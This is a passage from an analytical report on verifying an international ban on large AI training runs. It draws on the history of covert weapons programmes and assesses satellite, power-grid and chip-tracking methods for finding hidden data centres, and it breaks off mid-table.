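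Around 2001 Syria began building a reactor in the desert near the Euphrates, with North Korean help. By 2006 American analysts had noticed the building on satellite images but could not work out what it was for. Israel obtained photographs from inside it early in 2007, and its aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, the political scientist Vipin Narang says that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, "came within weeks of the finish line", but only the reactor was that close to completion. To get plutonium for a bomb, Syria would still have had to run the reactor for months and then extract the plutonium from the fuel, and nobody has found a plant for doing that. The IAEA concluded only in 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

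Iran began working on centrifuges in the mid-1980s and got designs and parts from the Khan network. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which turned out to be an enrichment plant. Western intelligence agencies probably knew already. Iran argued that building the plant broke no rule, because its agreement with the IAEA required it to report a new plant only six months before nuclear material arrived. But the IAEA found that Iran had earlier tested centrifuges elsewhere with undeclared uranium, which was a clear breach.

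Iran's second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow near the city of Qom, stayed secret for a much shorter time. Foreign agencies watch a country much more closely once they have caught it hiding something. Iran seems to have started work on the plant around 2006, and Western agencies were confident of its purpose by early 2009. Iran reported the site to the IAEA that September, presumably because it had learned that others knew. The American, British and French leaders announced the discovery four days later, before Iran had installed any centrifuges there.

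The IAEA's first inspections in North Korea showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted, according to Baker. Enrichment was harder to check. Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* contrasts it with the country's reactors, which were large sites that outsiders already knew about. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme but did not say where the plant was.

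In November 2010 North Korea voluntarily showed a uranium enrichment plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The plant was at Yongbyon, the nuclear site that outsiders watched most closely. His hosts said the hall held 2,000 centrifuges and that they had built it since expelling inspectors in April 2009. North Korea could hardly have built it so quickly without practising somewhere else first, and analysts have since identified a suspected older plant near Pyongyang.

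### The cases side by side

The dates below are approximate. "Firm knowledge" means that a foreign government or inspectorate was confident that the programme existed and knew roughly what it was.

| Programme | Start | First outside suspicion | Firm knowledge | Public proof | What exposed it | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | 1981 | 1980s | 1991 | 1991 | Inspections after a lost war | A few grams of bomb material at most |
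| Iraq, biological | 1985 | By 1991 | 1995 | 1995 | Import records, then a defection | Filled bombs and warheads |
| Soviet Union, biological | 1971 | By 1980 | 1989 | 1992 | A defector | Large-scale production |
| South Africa, nuclear | 1974 | 1976 | 1977 | 1993 | A test site, probably seen by satellite | Test shafts but no bomb material |
| South Africa, chemical and biological | 1981 | By 1994 | 1997 | 1997 | An arrest in a drugs case | Already over |
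| Libya, nuclear | Early 1980s | About 2000 | 2003 | 2003 | Spies among the suppliers | Many parts, no complete cascade |
| Syria, reactor | 2001 | By 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | Photographs from inside | Reactor nearly finished |
| Iran, enrichment (Natanz) | 1985 | 1990s | 2002 | 2003 | Foreign intelligence and an exile group | Small pilot plant |
| Iran, Fordow | 2006 | About 2007 | 2009 | 2009 | Foreign intelligence | Building without centrifuges |
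| North Korea, enrichment | Late 1990s | By 2002 | 2010 | 2010 | North Korea showed it to visitors | 2,000 centrifuges |

The median time from a programme's start to outsiders having firm knowledge of it is about eleven years. Outsiders knew sooner, after three to six years, in only three cases: South Africa's bomb, Syria's reactor and Fordow. In each case the state had built something large and distinctive in a fixed place, and a covert AI project with a big data centre would have to do the same. All three biological programmes lasted at least ten years.

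Routine treaty inspections did not provide the first firm knowledge of a programme in any of the ten cases. Inspectors uncovered both Iraqi programmes, but they used powers that the Security Council had imposed on Iraq after its defeat.

Secret weapons programmes often continued after other governments discovered them, as in the Soviet Union, South Africa, Iran and North Korea. Syria's and Libya's nuclear programmes ended within a year of discovery, but Israel had bombed Syria's reactor and Libya badly wanted sanctions lifted.

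### Does hiding work?

Narang classified the states that sought nuclear weapons by how they pursued them. According to MIT, at least 29 countries explored nuclear weapons, 19 tried to build them and 10 succeeded. Six of the 10 were large powers, from the United States to India, that built weapons openly or could not be stopped. Another three (Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) had a powerful ally that tolerated the project. The other states that tried had to hide their programmes. *Seeking The Bomb*, Switzer's (2024) review of Narang's book, reports that only one of these ten attempts succeeded, South Africa's.

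On these figures, all nine states that did not rely on hiding got the bomb, against one in ten of those that did. Hiding explains only part of the difference, because states hid when they were weak enough for others to stop them, and many would probably have done badly with any strategy. Iraq's programme ended because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, and Libya could not get its centrifuges to work together. The record is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the United States or China hid an AI project, since neither is weak in this way. The closest precedent is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which is outside Narang's nuclear sample.

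### How a yearly chance of discovery adds up

Suppose that outsiders have the same chance, *p*, of discovering a programme in each year that it runs. The share of programmes still hidden after *n* years is then:

share still hidden = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If outsiders find 7% of the still-hidden programmes each year, then out of 100 programmes, 93 are still hidden after one year, about 86 after two, 70 after five, 48 after ten and 23 after twenty. The half-life, or the time it takes for half the programmes to be found, is just under ten years at this rate. It would be about 23 years at 3% a year and about three years at 20%.

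A discovery rate of 7% a year is close to what the table implies. The ten programmes ran for a total of about 115 years before outsiders had firm knowledge of them, which works out to 9% a year. The median of eleven years before discovery implies 6%. At either rate, a project that needed two years would have a more than 80% chance of finishing undiscovered. A covert AI project could have a very different yearly risk of discovery, but it would be exposed to that risk for much less time than the weapons programmes.

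The formula also assumes that every programme is equally easy to find, which is clearly false. If half of all programmes had a 20% yearly risk of being found and the other half 2%, 46% would still be hidden after ten years, almost the same as before. But more would be found within two years (20% instead of 14%), and more would last twenty years (34% instead of 23%), because the survivors would nearly all be well hidden. A programme's risk also changes over time. South Africa's rose sharply when it dug test shafts in open desert, and Libya's when it ordered 10,000 centrifuges.

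### What the sample leaves out

All these figures come from programmes that were found. If another five ran for ten years each and ended unnoticed, the estimated chance of detection would fall from 9% to 6% a year. Nobody knows whether the number of undetected programmes is zero or twenty.

Baker gives two reasons to expect few unknown nuclear programmes. States build nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, which both require others to know about the weapons, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. The argument is convincing for finished bombs but less so for projects that a government dropped early, and the IAEA did miss weapons-related research in Yugoslavia. The argument may not apply to AI at all, because a state could use a model for research, hacking or military planning without telling anyone it had one.

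The sample is also skewed in the other direction. Programmes that stayed hidden for decades become famous, while those that outsiders caught early tend to be forgotten. The table omits Taiwan, for example, where the United States had an informant high up in the nuclear research institute and made the government shut down the work in 1988. It also omits governments that never tried because they expected to be caught.

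The count of discovered programmes depends almost as much on definitions as on missing cases. Narang treats South Africa as the one state that hid successfully, although foreign governments found its test site within a few years. He judges success by whether the state got the bomb, whereas the table records when others knew it was trying. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count four clear secret nuclear efforts that outsiders have uncovered since 1991: Iraq's, Iran's, Syria's and North Korea's. They leave out Libya's, which would raise their total to five.

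Governments also disagree about how much certainty they need. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

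### How well outsiders judged what they saw

Intelligence agencies have often been wrong about nuclear programmes, but more often by exaggerating them than by missing them. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. It found that the United States overestimated their progress much more often than it underestimated it or got it right, mainly for policy-related reasons. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) found that most forecasts of how many countries would get the bomb predicted too many, and that independent experts did worse than the intelligence agencies.

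American intelligence agencies misjudged when the first Soviet bomb would arrive. They put the most probable date at 1953, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The agencies improved with practice. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) covers close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Nearly 80% of those that could be tested were right, and most of the mistakes came early.

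These results are less reassuring for an AI ban than they look, because an agency can be right about a government's intentions, or exaggerate its progress, without knowing where its plants are. The United States was in roughly that position with North Korea in 2002. Agencies that tend to exaggerate also raise false alarms, as they did over Iraq in 2003.

How easily outsiders can detect a secret programme depends heavily on the technology. According to MIT News, the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp thinks plutonium production is easier to detect than enrichment, because reactors give off a lot of heat and processing their fuel releases telltale chemicals, while a centrifuge plant gives off little of either. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) reviewed the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build basic centrifuges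 without foreign help, and that detecting a secret programme would be "enormously difficult". Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen of the countries managed it with very modest technical resources.

Western agencies identified Iran's Fordow enrichment plant within about three years, which is a counterexample to Kemp's argument. But they were already watching Iran closely and could combine satellite images with other intelligence. The argument is stronger for a country that nobody suspects.

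A data centre for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run resembles a reactor more than a centrifuge plant, because it would give off nearly all of its 130 megawatts as heat. A centrifuge plant big enough to supply one bomb a year needs a few hundred kilowatts at most, enough for only a few hundred H100s.

### Is hiding getting easier?

Allison and Herzog model nuclear proliferation as a race between technologies that help a state hide and technologies that help others find it. They give each side an index and subtract one from the other:

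relative advantage = hiding index − detection index

The model starts with hiding at 20 points and detection at 50. A formula turns the gap between them into a probability of detection, which is close to 100% while detection is far ahead, about 50% when the two are level, and never below 10%. Hiding improves smoothly as AI and manufacturing tools get better, while detection improves in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis. The model assumes that a state somewhere in the world starts a secret weapons effort about once every twenty years.

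| AI progress over the decade | Chance of at least one undetected attempt | With a crash programme to improve detection |
|---|---|---|
| AI levels off | 16% | Almost 0% |
| Hiding tools double about every two years | 23% | 12% |
| Hiding tools double every seven months | 33% | 32% |

If weak detection also tempts more states to try, the 33% becomes 76%. The crash programme then brings it down to 59%.

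Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to structure analysis, not a forecast, and its results depend heavily on its inputs. Even in the first row, nearly all the risk comes after year six, when the assumed growth rates let hiding overtake detection. The assumed rate of attempts rests partly on a count of programmes that outsiders uncovered, so it has the same gap as the table of cases. It is also a rate for the whole world, so the 5% a year behind it is not one programme's chance of discovery.

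Better detection helps most when it comes early. Allison and Herzog estimate that, when hiding improves quickly, introducing a detection upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade. This is an argument for building the monitoring for an AI ban before the ban takes effect.

AI also helps investigators find secret programmes. For the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise*, analysts applied machine learning to more than four million trade records and got 50 new leads on risky nuclear trade. The two-year project identified at least ten companies and other entities that the American government then added to an export control list. A suspicious trader is only a lead, and a state that makes its own equipment leaves few trade records, so the project's summary goes too far in suggesting that evading detection may one day be impossible. But the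 method should work well for AI chips, since most countries have to import them.

### What secrecy cost the programmes

Secrecy can slow a project down even if nobody discovers it. India is the clearest example. The political scientist Gaurav Kampani, whose research South Asian Voices' *Article Review* summarises, argues that India had nuclear weapons by 1989 or 1990 but no reliable way to deliver them until possibly 1996. He blames the delay on India hiding the programme from parts of its own government as well as from foreigners, which prevented people who needed to work together from doing so.

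Iran's enrichment programme is close to a natural experiment in how much secrecy slows work down. In about 17 years of secret work, Iran built only a small pilot plant. It began enriching openly at Natanz in 2006, and by autumn 2009 it had installed more than 8,000 centrifuges. Secrecy can't account for the whole difference, because some of the later speed came from what Iran's engineers had learned in the secret years. But during those years Iran had also been working with old designs and some second-hand parts, because those were what a smuggling network could supply.

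Secrecy also limited the size of facilities. Iran designed Natanz for about 50,000 centrifuges and Fordow for about 3,000. American officials still thought Fordow could produce enough uranium for about one bomb a year.

The evidence that secrecy led to expensive duplication is weaker. Iraq worked on several enrichment methods at once and planned a second copy of its main electromagnetic plant. But the United States, with far more money, also pursued several methods during the Second World War in case any one of them failed. Secrecy seems a more likely reason for Iraq's choice of an old method that used a lot of electricity, since Iraq could build much of the equipment without attracting attention from foreign suppliers.

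Secrecy seems to have hindered other programmes very little. South Africa completed its first device about five years after the start date in the table, about as long as Britain and France took. It had a head start because it was already building a publicly announced enrichment plant. The Soviet biological programme grew to at least 25,000 people while almost nobody outside knew its size. The American wartime bomb project was also secret and took about three years, although it had an enormous budget and Soviet spies inside it.

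In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that Libya's own political and bureaucratic institutions, and possibly Iraq's, seem to have slowed their weapons programmes. If so, these programmes would have struggled even in the open, and their delays overstate how much secrecy slowed them.

How much secrecy delayed a programme seems to have depended mostly on whether the state could make what it needed. South Africa and the Soviet Union largely could, and lost little time. Iran and Libya had to buy in secret, and lost years, perhaps more than a decade in Iran's case. A great power that already owned its chips would be closer to South Africa and the Soviet Union.

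Smaller scale could matter more for AI than it did for bombs. A plant with 6% of the centrifuges can still make a usable weapon, only more slowly, whereas a hidden data centre with 6% of its rivals' chips would fall further behind every year if the rivals kept training larger models. If the rivals obeyed a ban, the hidden data centre could catch up by running for longer, but each extra year would give them another chance to find it.

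## How visible is a hidden data centre, and what would hiding it cost?

A large data centre needs a strong power supply and usually backup generators. It also needs cooling equipment, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Most of this equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Published research suggests that outsiders could find most data centres of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody tried to hide them, while much smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings. Few people have studied how well a determined government could hide a large one, so that is far less certain.

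### What satellite images show

Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of AI data centres, and its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid.

The cooling units also give a rough idea of a site's size. Analysts count them, estimate the capacity of each from its fans and dimensions, and allow for heat that doesn't come from the computers:

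computers' power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Errors can be much bigger if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

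The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders cleared the land, to August 2026, when it held about 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI inferred that the first building was running by June 2025, partly because coloured smears in the images showed that the cooling fans were turning. Later clues included water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside. Anyone watching the site from the start would have had about 20 months' warning before the first building opened. Even at its August 2026 size, the site would need about a year for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. But construction began with an official ceremony, so nobody had to search for the site.

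The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has checked companies' claims against satellite images of two other sites. The first case in its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

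The second case is Colossus, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, where FAS could pick out the substations, gas turbines and cooling units. Epoch AI used its cooling model to estimate the site's capacity at 200 to 500 MW, a wide range that includes the published figure of 300 MW. In spring 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines there, although xAI had permission for only 15. The company began removing the extra ones after residents complained.

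In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. FAS thinks satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings can look too generic to recognise, and it describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. Images also reveal nothing about the chips inside. Clouds can block the view, and a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, though the price would matter less to a government with its own satellites.

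Epoch AI's experience is a little more encouraging. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found data centres by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft sites close to one of Meta's in Ohio. Comparing buildings with a company's known sites would help less in finding a secret data centre, which might not resemble anything its owner had built before.

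### Other methods and the access they need

Satellites have one great advantage over every other method, which is that the country under observation does not have to agree.

| Method | What it can show | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling, generators, substations | None |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features in finer detail and from the side | Permission to fly over |
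| Electricity records | Heavy demand that barely changes from day to night | Help from the power company |
| Vibration and noise sensors | Machinery running, even underground | A place near a site already under suspicion |
| On-site inspection | The chips themselves | Entry to the building |

Some satellites record heat as well as light. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, published one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with details as small as 3.5 metres. The image shows which cooling systems and substations are active, so heat images could help analysts tell a working site from an idle one. But the heat from an AI data centre would look much the same as the heat from a bitcoin mine, because both are buildings full of hot computers.

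A government running a covert project could withhold or falsify the country's electricity records. Those records also miss any site that generates its own power, although generators large enough for a big data centre would probably show up in images, as xAI's turbines did.

A cluster could also hide its power use by sharing an electricity supply with a much larger industrial plant. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) counts around fifty industrial sites in the United States where about 20,000 chips, drawing 30 MW, might not stand out. These sites each use an average of 150 MW or more. All are in heavily documented industries such as oil refining, steel and chip manufacturing, and about half generate their own electricity. Inspectors could plausibly visit fifty sites, but the list would be much longer for smaller clusters.

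Inspection is the only method in the table that can establish what a building contains. Scher and Thiergart note that governments could start physical inspections immediately, without waiting for new technology. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removed them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, adds checks for hidden rooms that could hold an undeclared cluster. These measures work well at declared facilities, but to inspect a hidden one, inspectors need its address and the right to enter, a right that would be hardest to get at a military base.

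Paper records can reveal where a data centre is. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' documents could help identify a site. In the United States, companies normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and local authorities often publish the applications, which Epoch AI relies on heavily. A government hiding its own project would presumably publish nothing, so outsiders would have to rely more on evidence from foreign suppliers.

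### How detection depends on size

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the physical clues fade as a data centre gets smaller.

| Size | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other large data centres, some factories, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
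| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of American businesses |

Cooling is the best clue to a hidden data centre at the top of this range. About 43% of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of tall cooling towers next to it looks unusual for a building that small. A data centre a tenth of that size has no such towers, and one with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container.

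From this, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most unconcealed sites of about 10,000 H100e or more, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. If a state actively hides its sites, they think nobody could rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They put the upper limit at roughly a million chips, which is about the number that can't be traced to an owner.

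The 10,000 figure comes largely from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real cut-off could be as low as about 3,000 H100e. Four missed sites are also very few to base a general rule on. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single study. They think it shows that sites of 10,000 H100e can be detected, but leaves open whether more effort, or the methods of intelligence agencies, could find smaller ones.

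The figure may also be too optimistic, because some of the world's larger AI data centres currently lack the main visual clue, cooling fans outside the building. A standard Amazon data centre has no obvious outdoor fans, although Amazon wasn't trying to hide it, and Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

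Koopmanschap and Barten's other main evidence is Epoch AI's catalogue, which at the time covered sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The catalogue has since grown quickly and now lists 99 sites. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%.

Neither percentage measures how well a search for hidden sites would do. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest data centres and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so it has not looked hard for much of what is missing. But it found many of its sites through company announcements, news reports and social media, which a covert project would avoid. It also warns that it may never hear of some obscure sites below 100 MW. A 100 MW site could run about 75,000 H100s, well above the level at which Koopmanschap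 and Barten expect outsiders to find most sites. Software may be able to recognise a data centre of that size in an image, but only if someone gives it an image of the right place.

Whether a cut-off of 10,000 H100e is low enough depends on the limit in the ban. A site of that size would need nearly eight years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so monitors enforcing the highest limit could tolerate missing one. Under the lowest limit, a thousand H100s would be enough to break the ban, and satellite images would do little to help find them.

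Scher and Thiergart consider twenty data centres, each with 5,000 H100s, that train one model together. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each site, and that it would accept the extra cost of splitting the run, even at 30%.

More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If outsiders had a 5% chance of finding each site within a year, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of the twenty. This assumes that each discovery is independent. If the state hid all twenty in the same way, outsiders would be more likely to find either none or, once they had learned what to look for, many.

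### Telling data centres from factories

Monitors who can spot every large, hot building with a heavy power supply will also find many legitimate ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. Most of these data centres may have little to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI, though AI's share has probably risen a lot since then.

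Many other kinds of site use power steadily day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. Metal smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories have similar demand, as do some large hospitals and universities.

Suppose that 2,000 sites in a country draw more than 10 MW around the clock, and that one of them is a covert AI project. A test that always flags the covert project and clears 95% of the other sites would also flag about 100 innocent ones, so each flagged site would have only about a 1% chance of being the covert project. A second test that was equally accurate and made unrelated errors would cut the number of innocent sites flagged to about five.

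Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power records for this reason, but they treat the two as independent, which seems too optimistic. A chemical plant that uses a lot of electricity probably also has a substation and cooling towers, so it could look suspicious on both. Someone would have to go inside to tell whether it was a data centre, as in Iraq, where even inspectors who had noticed Tarmiya's enormous power supply did not at first understand what it was for.

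A ban with inspections would make the list much shorter, since monitors could cross off every declared facility they had visited. But some large data centres run governments' classified networks. Scher and Thiergart expect states to resist opening these to foreign inspectors, so a refusal would be only weak evidence of cheating.

### The cost of concealment

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) is the most detailed published assessment of a way to hide AI computing. It examines whether a state could run the equivalent of 100,000 H100s on the seabed and whether anyone would notice.

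Underwater data centres exist, but they are tiny compared with a large AI cluster. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020. They drew 240 kilowatts and contained no AI chips. Fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs a commercial site off Hainan and added about 400 servers there in 2025. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 MW, more than 600 times as much power as Microsoft's servers drew.

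The main difficulty with an underwater data centre would be repairs, not power or cooling. Undersea cables already carry far more electricity than it would need, and the sea would absorb the heat. But large training runs break down often. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. On land, technicians can unplug a faulty connection or clean a cable within minutes. Underwater, the chips would be in sealed containers, which operators can currently repair only by hauling them up.

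A rich state could work around the failures by installing spare chips and connections, but Teague and colleagues expect this to cause large delays and costs, which they don't quantify. They conclude that such a project would make sense only for a government that valued secrecy far more than efficiency.

Once it was running, the cluster could be very hard to find. Satellite cameras can't see tens of metres underwater. In most coastal waters, currents would spread the heat so widely that surface warming would be smaller than natural variation. The warming would stand out only in calm water, where it might be 0.7 to 2.4 °C. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the electrical equipment, but ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, and Teague and colleagues estimate that the microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, usually inside the country's territorial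 waters.

Teague and colleagues think outsiders would be more likely to discover the project during construction or repairs than in normal operation. To build the site, the state would need large pressure-proof containers, which perhaps 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide could make. Only about 60 ships can lay undersea cables, and fewer than half of those can handle the heavy power cables involved. Monitors can follow ships by satellite and radio signals, even when some switch off their transponders. Maintenance would bring ships back to the same spot repeatedly.

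They also judge that hiding a data centre would be much harder on the seabed than on land. They think an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier to build and maintain, though perhaps easier to detect once it was running. They discuss these options only briefly and do not estimate their cost. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise say that researchers have not investigated active concealment enough. There is therefore least published evidence on the methods a cheating state would most likely choose.

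Construction can also expose a data centre on land. FAS says it usually takes 18 to 30 months to go from planning a data centre to opening it. The clearest satellite evidence dates from that period. Before the roof goes on, the foundations can show how many rows of computers a hall will hold. A state that finished building before the ban took effect would avoid most of that scrutiny at the time. But satellite companies keep old images, so analysts who later received a tip could look back at the construction, much as American analysts did with their records of Sverdlovsk.

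## Could AI chips be tracked, and their use checked?

Governments could also look for a covert project by counting chips instead of searching for buildings. If they know where nearly all the world's AI chips are, the project has few left to use, however well its site is hidden. New chips would be fairly easy to count, but chips sold before the ban would be much harder to find. Most of the technology for checking how declared chips are being used also still needs years of work.

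### New chips

Very few companies can carry out the main steps in making an advanced AI chip. ASML alone makes the lithography machines that etch the finest circuits, and TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. These processors need high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that supply data very quickly), which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. Packaging then joins the processor and memory into a single unit. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates this step too, and that no other company can currently match its scale.

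Inspectors at a small number of plants could therefore count AI chips as they come off the line, record their serial numbers and follow each one to a declared facility. They could also check that quantities match between stages of production. If a packaging plant received enough memory for 105,000 chips but reported making only 100,000, it would have to account for the memory for the other 5,000, perhaps by showing inspectors the faulty units it had thrown away.

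Koopmanschap and Barten would also ban sending chips outside the regime without special permission, and would require any factory that inspectors could not track to stop production. They think this would be technically sufficient today, because governments could halt chip production altogether if tracking failed. They also think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. Its owner would also need lithography machines, and ASML presumably knows where it delivered each of its own. If a banned model could one day run on much simpler chips, a secret factory might become possible, but it would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

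China is the main complication. Its factories make some AI chips with older lithography machines. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speeds. Outsiders know about these factories but could count their output only if China let inspectors in. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so they reach their verdict of "sufficient" without addressing much of the political problem.

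A register would also work much better if it started early. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the latest year make up roughly 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold. Governments that began recording sales a year before a ban would therefore have recorded more than half of the stock by the time the ban took effect. Each year of delay multiplies the unrecorded stock by about 2.5.

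### What smuggling to China shows

Smuggling under existing export controls gives some idea of how many chips might evade a ban. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. A project that used all of those chips together could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about six weeks.

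Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China from both ends of the trade. One estimate starts with chips that disappeared outside China. Indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025 describe nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI lowered that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It guessed that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of all diversion, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion, but it allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The resulting median was 530,000 H100e.

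The other estimate starts with the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers and learned roughly how much some of them sold. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by a range of plausible sales per seller, added an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves, and got a median of 700,000.

The two results agree fairly well, but neither is reliable. Two cases account for almost nine tenths of the alleged diversion. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. In the other, press reports say that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 went to China. The gap came to light only because import records could be compared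 with a count of the chips on site, which is the simplest form of material accountancy.

Earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than independent estimates would provide, because ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

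A treaty would probably let fewer smuggled chips through than the export controls do. Only the exporting side enforces those controls, and no international register shows where each chip ends up. If China joined a ban, its own police would have a reason to look for smuggled chips. Catching one seller can also expose earlier deliveries, as happened with the Khan nuclear smuggling network. But the treaty couldn't rely on Chinese police if their government were cheating, and the chips already smuggled would still be in China when the ban began. Those chips are probably spread among many owners, since one seller told reporters that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A government that wanted to use them in secret would have to collect them first.

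### How many chips could go missing

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures are evidently in H100 equivalents (H100e), not physical chips, because Epoch AI describes Google's 5 million H100e as about a quarter of the world total. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Chinese owners have 1.12 million, and smaller companies and unknown buyers have the other 3.4 million or so. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

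Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses sales figures, company accounts and analysts' estimates to show roughly who bought the chips. It does not show where the chips are or who is using them, so it traces them in a weaker sense than a treaty would. It also does not adjust China's share for smuggling, so the total probably includes smuggled chips under the names of other owners, some of whom no longer have them. Governments could do much better, because they could demand sales records and send inspectors.

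But inspectors would have to track nearly all the chips, because a small share of such a large stock is still a lot of chips. If they tracked 98.5% of the 20.2 million, about 300,000 would be missing. The table shows how long a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take on the missing chips at 40% utilisation, in the worst case where one project had all of them.

| Share of the stock tracked | H100e missing | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
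|---|---|---|
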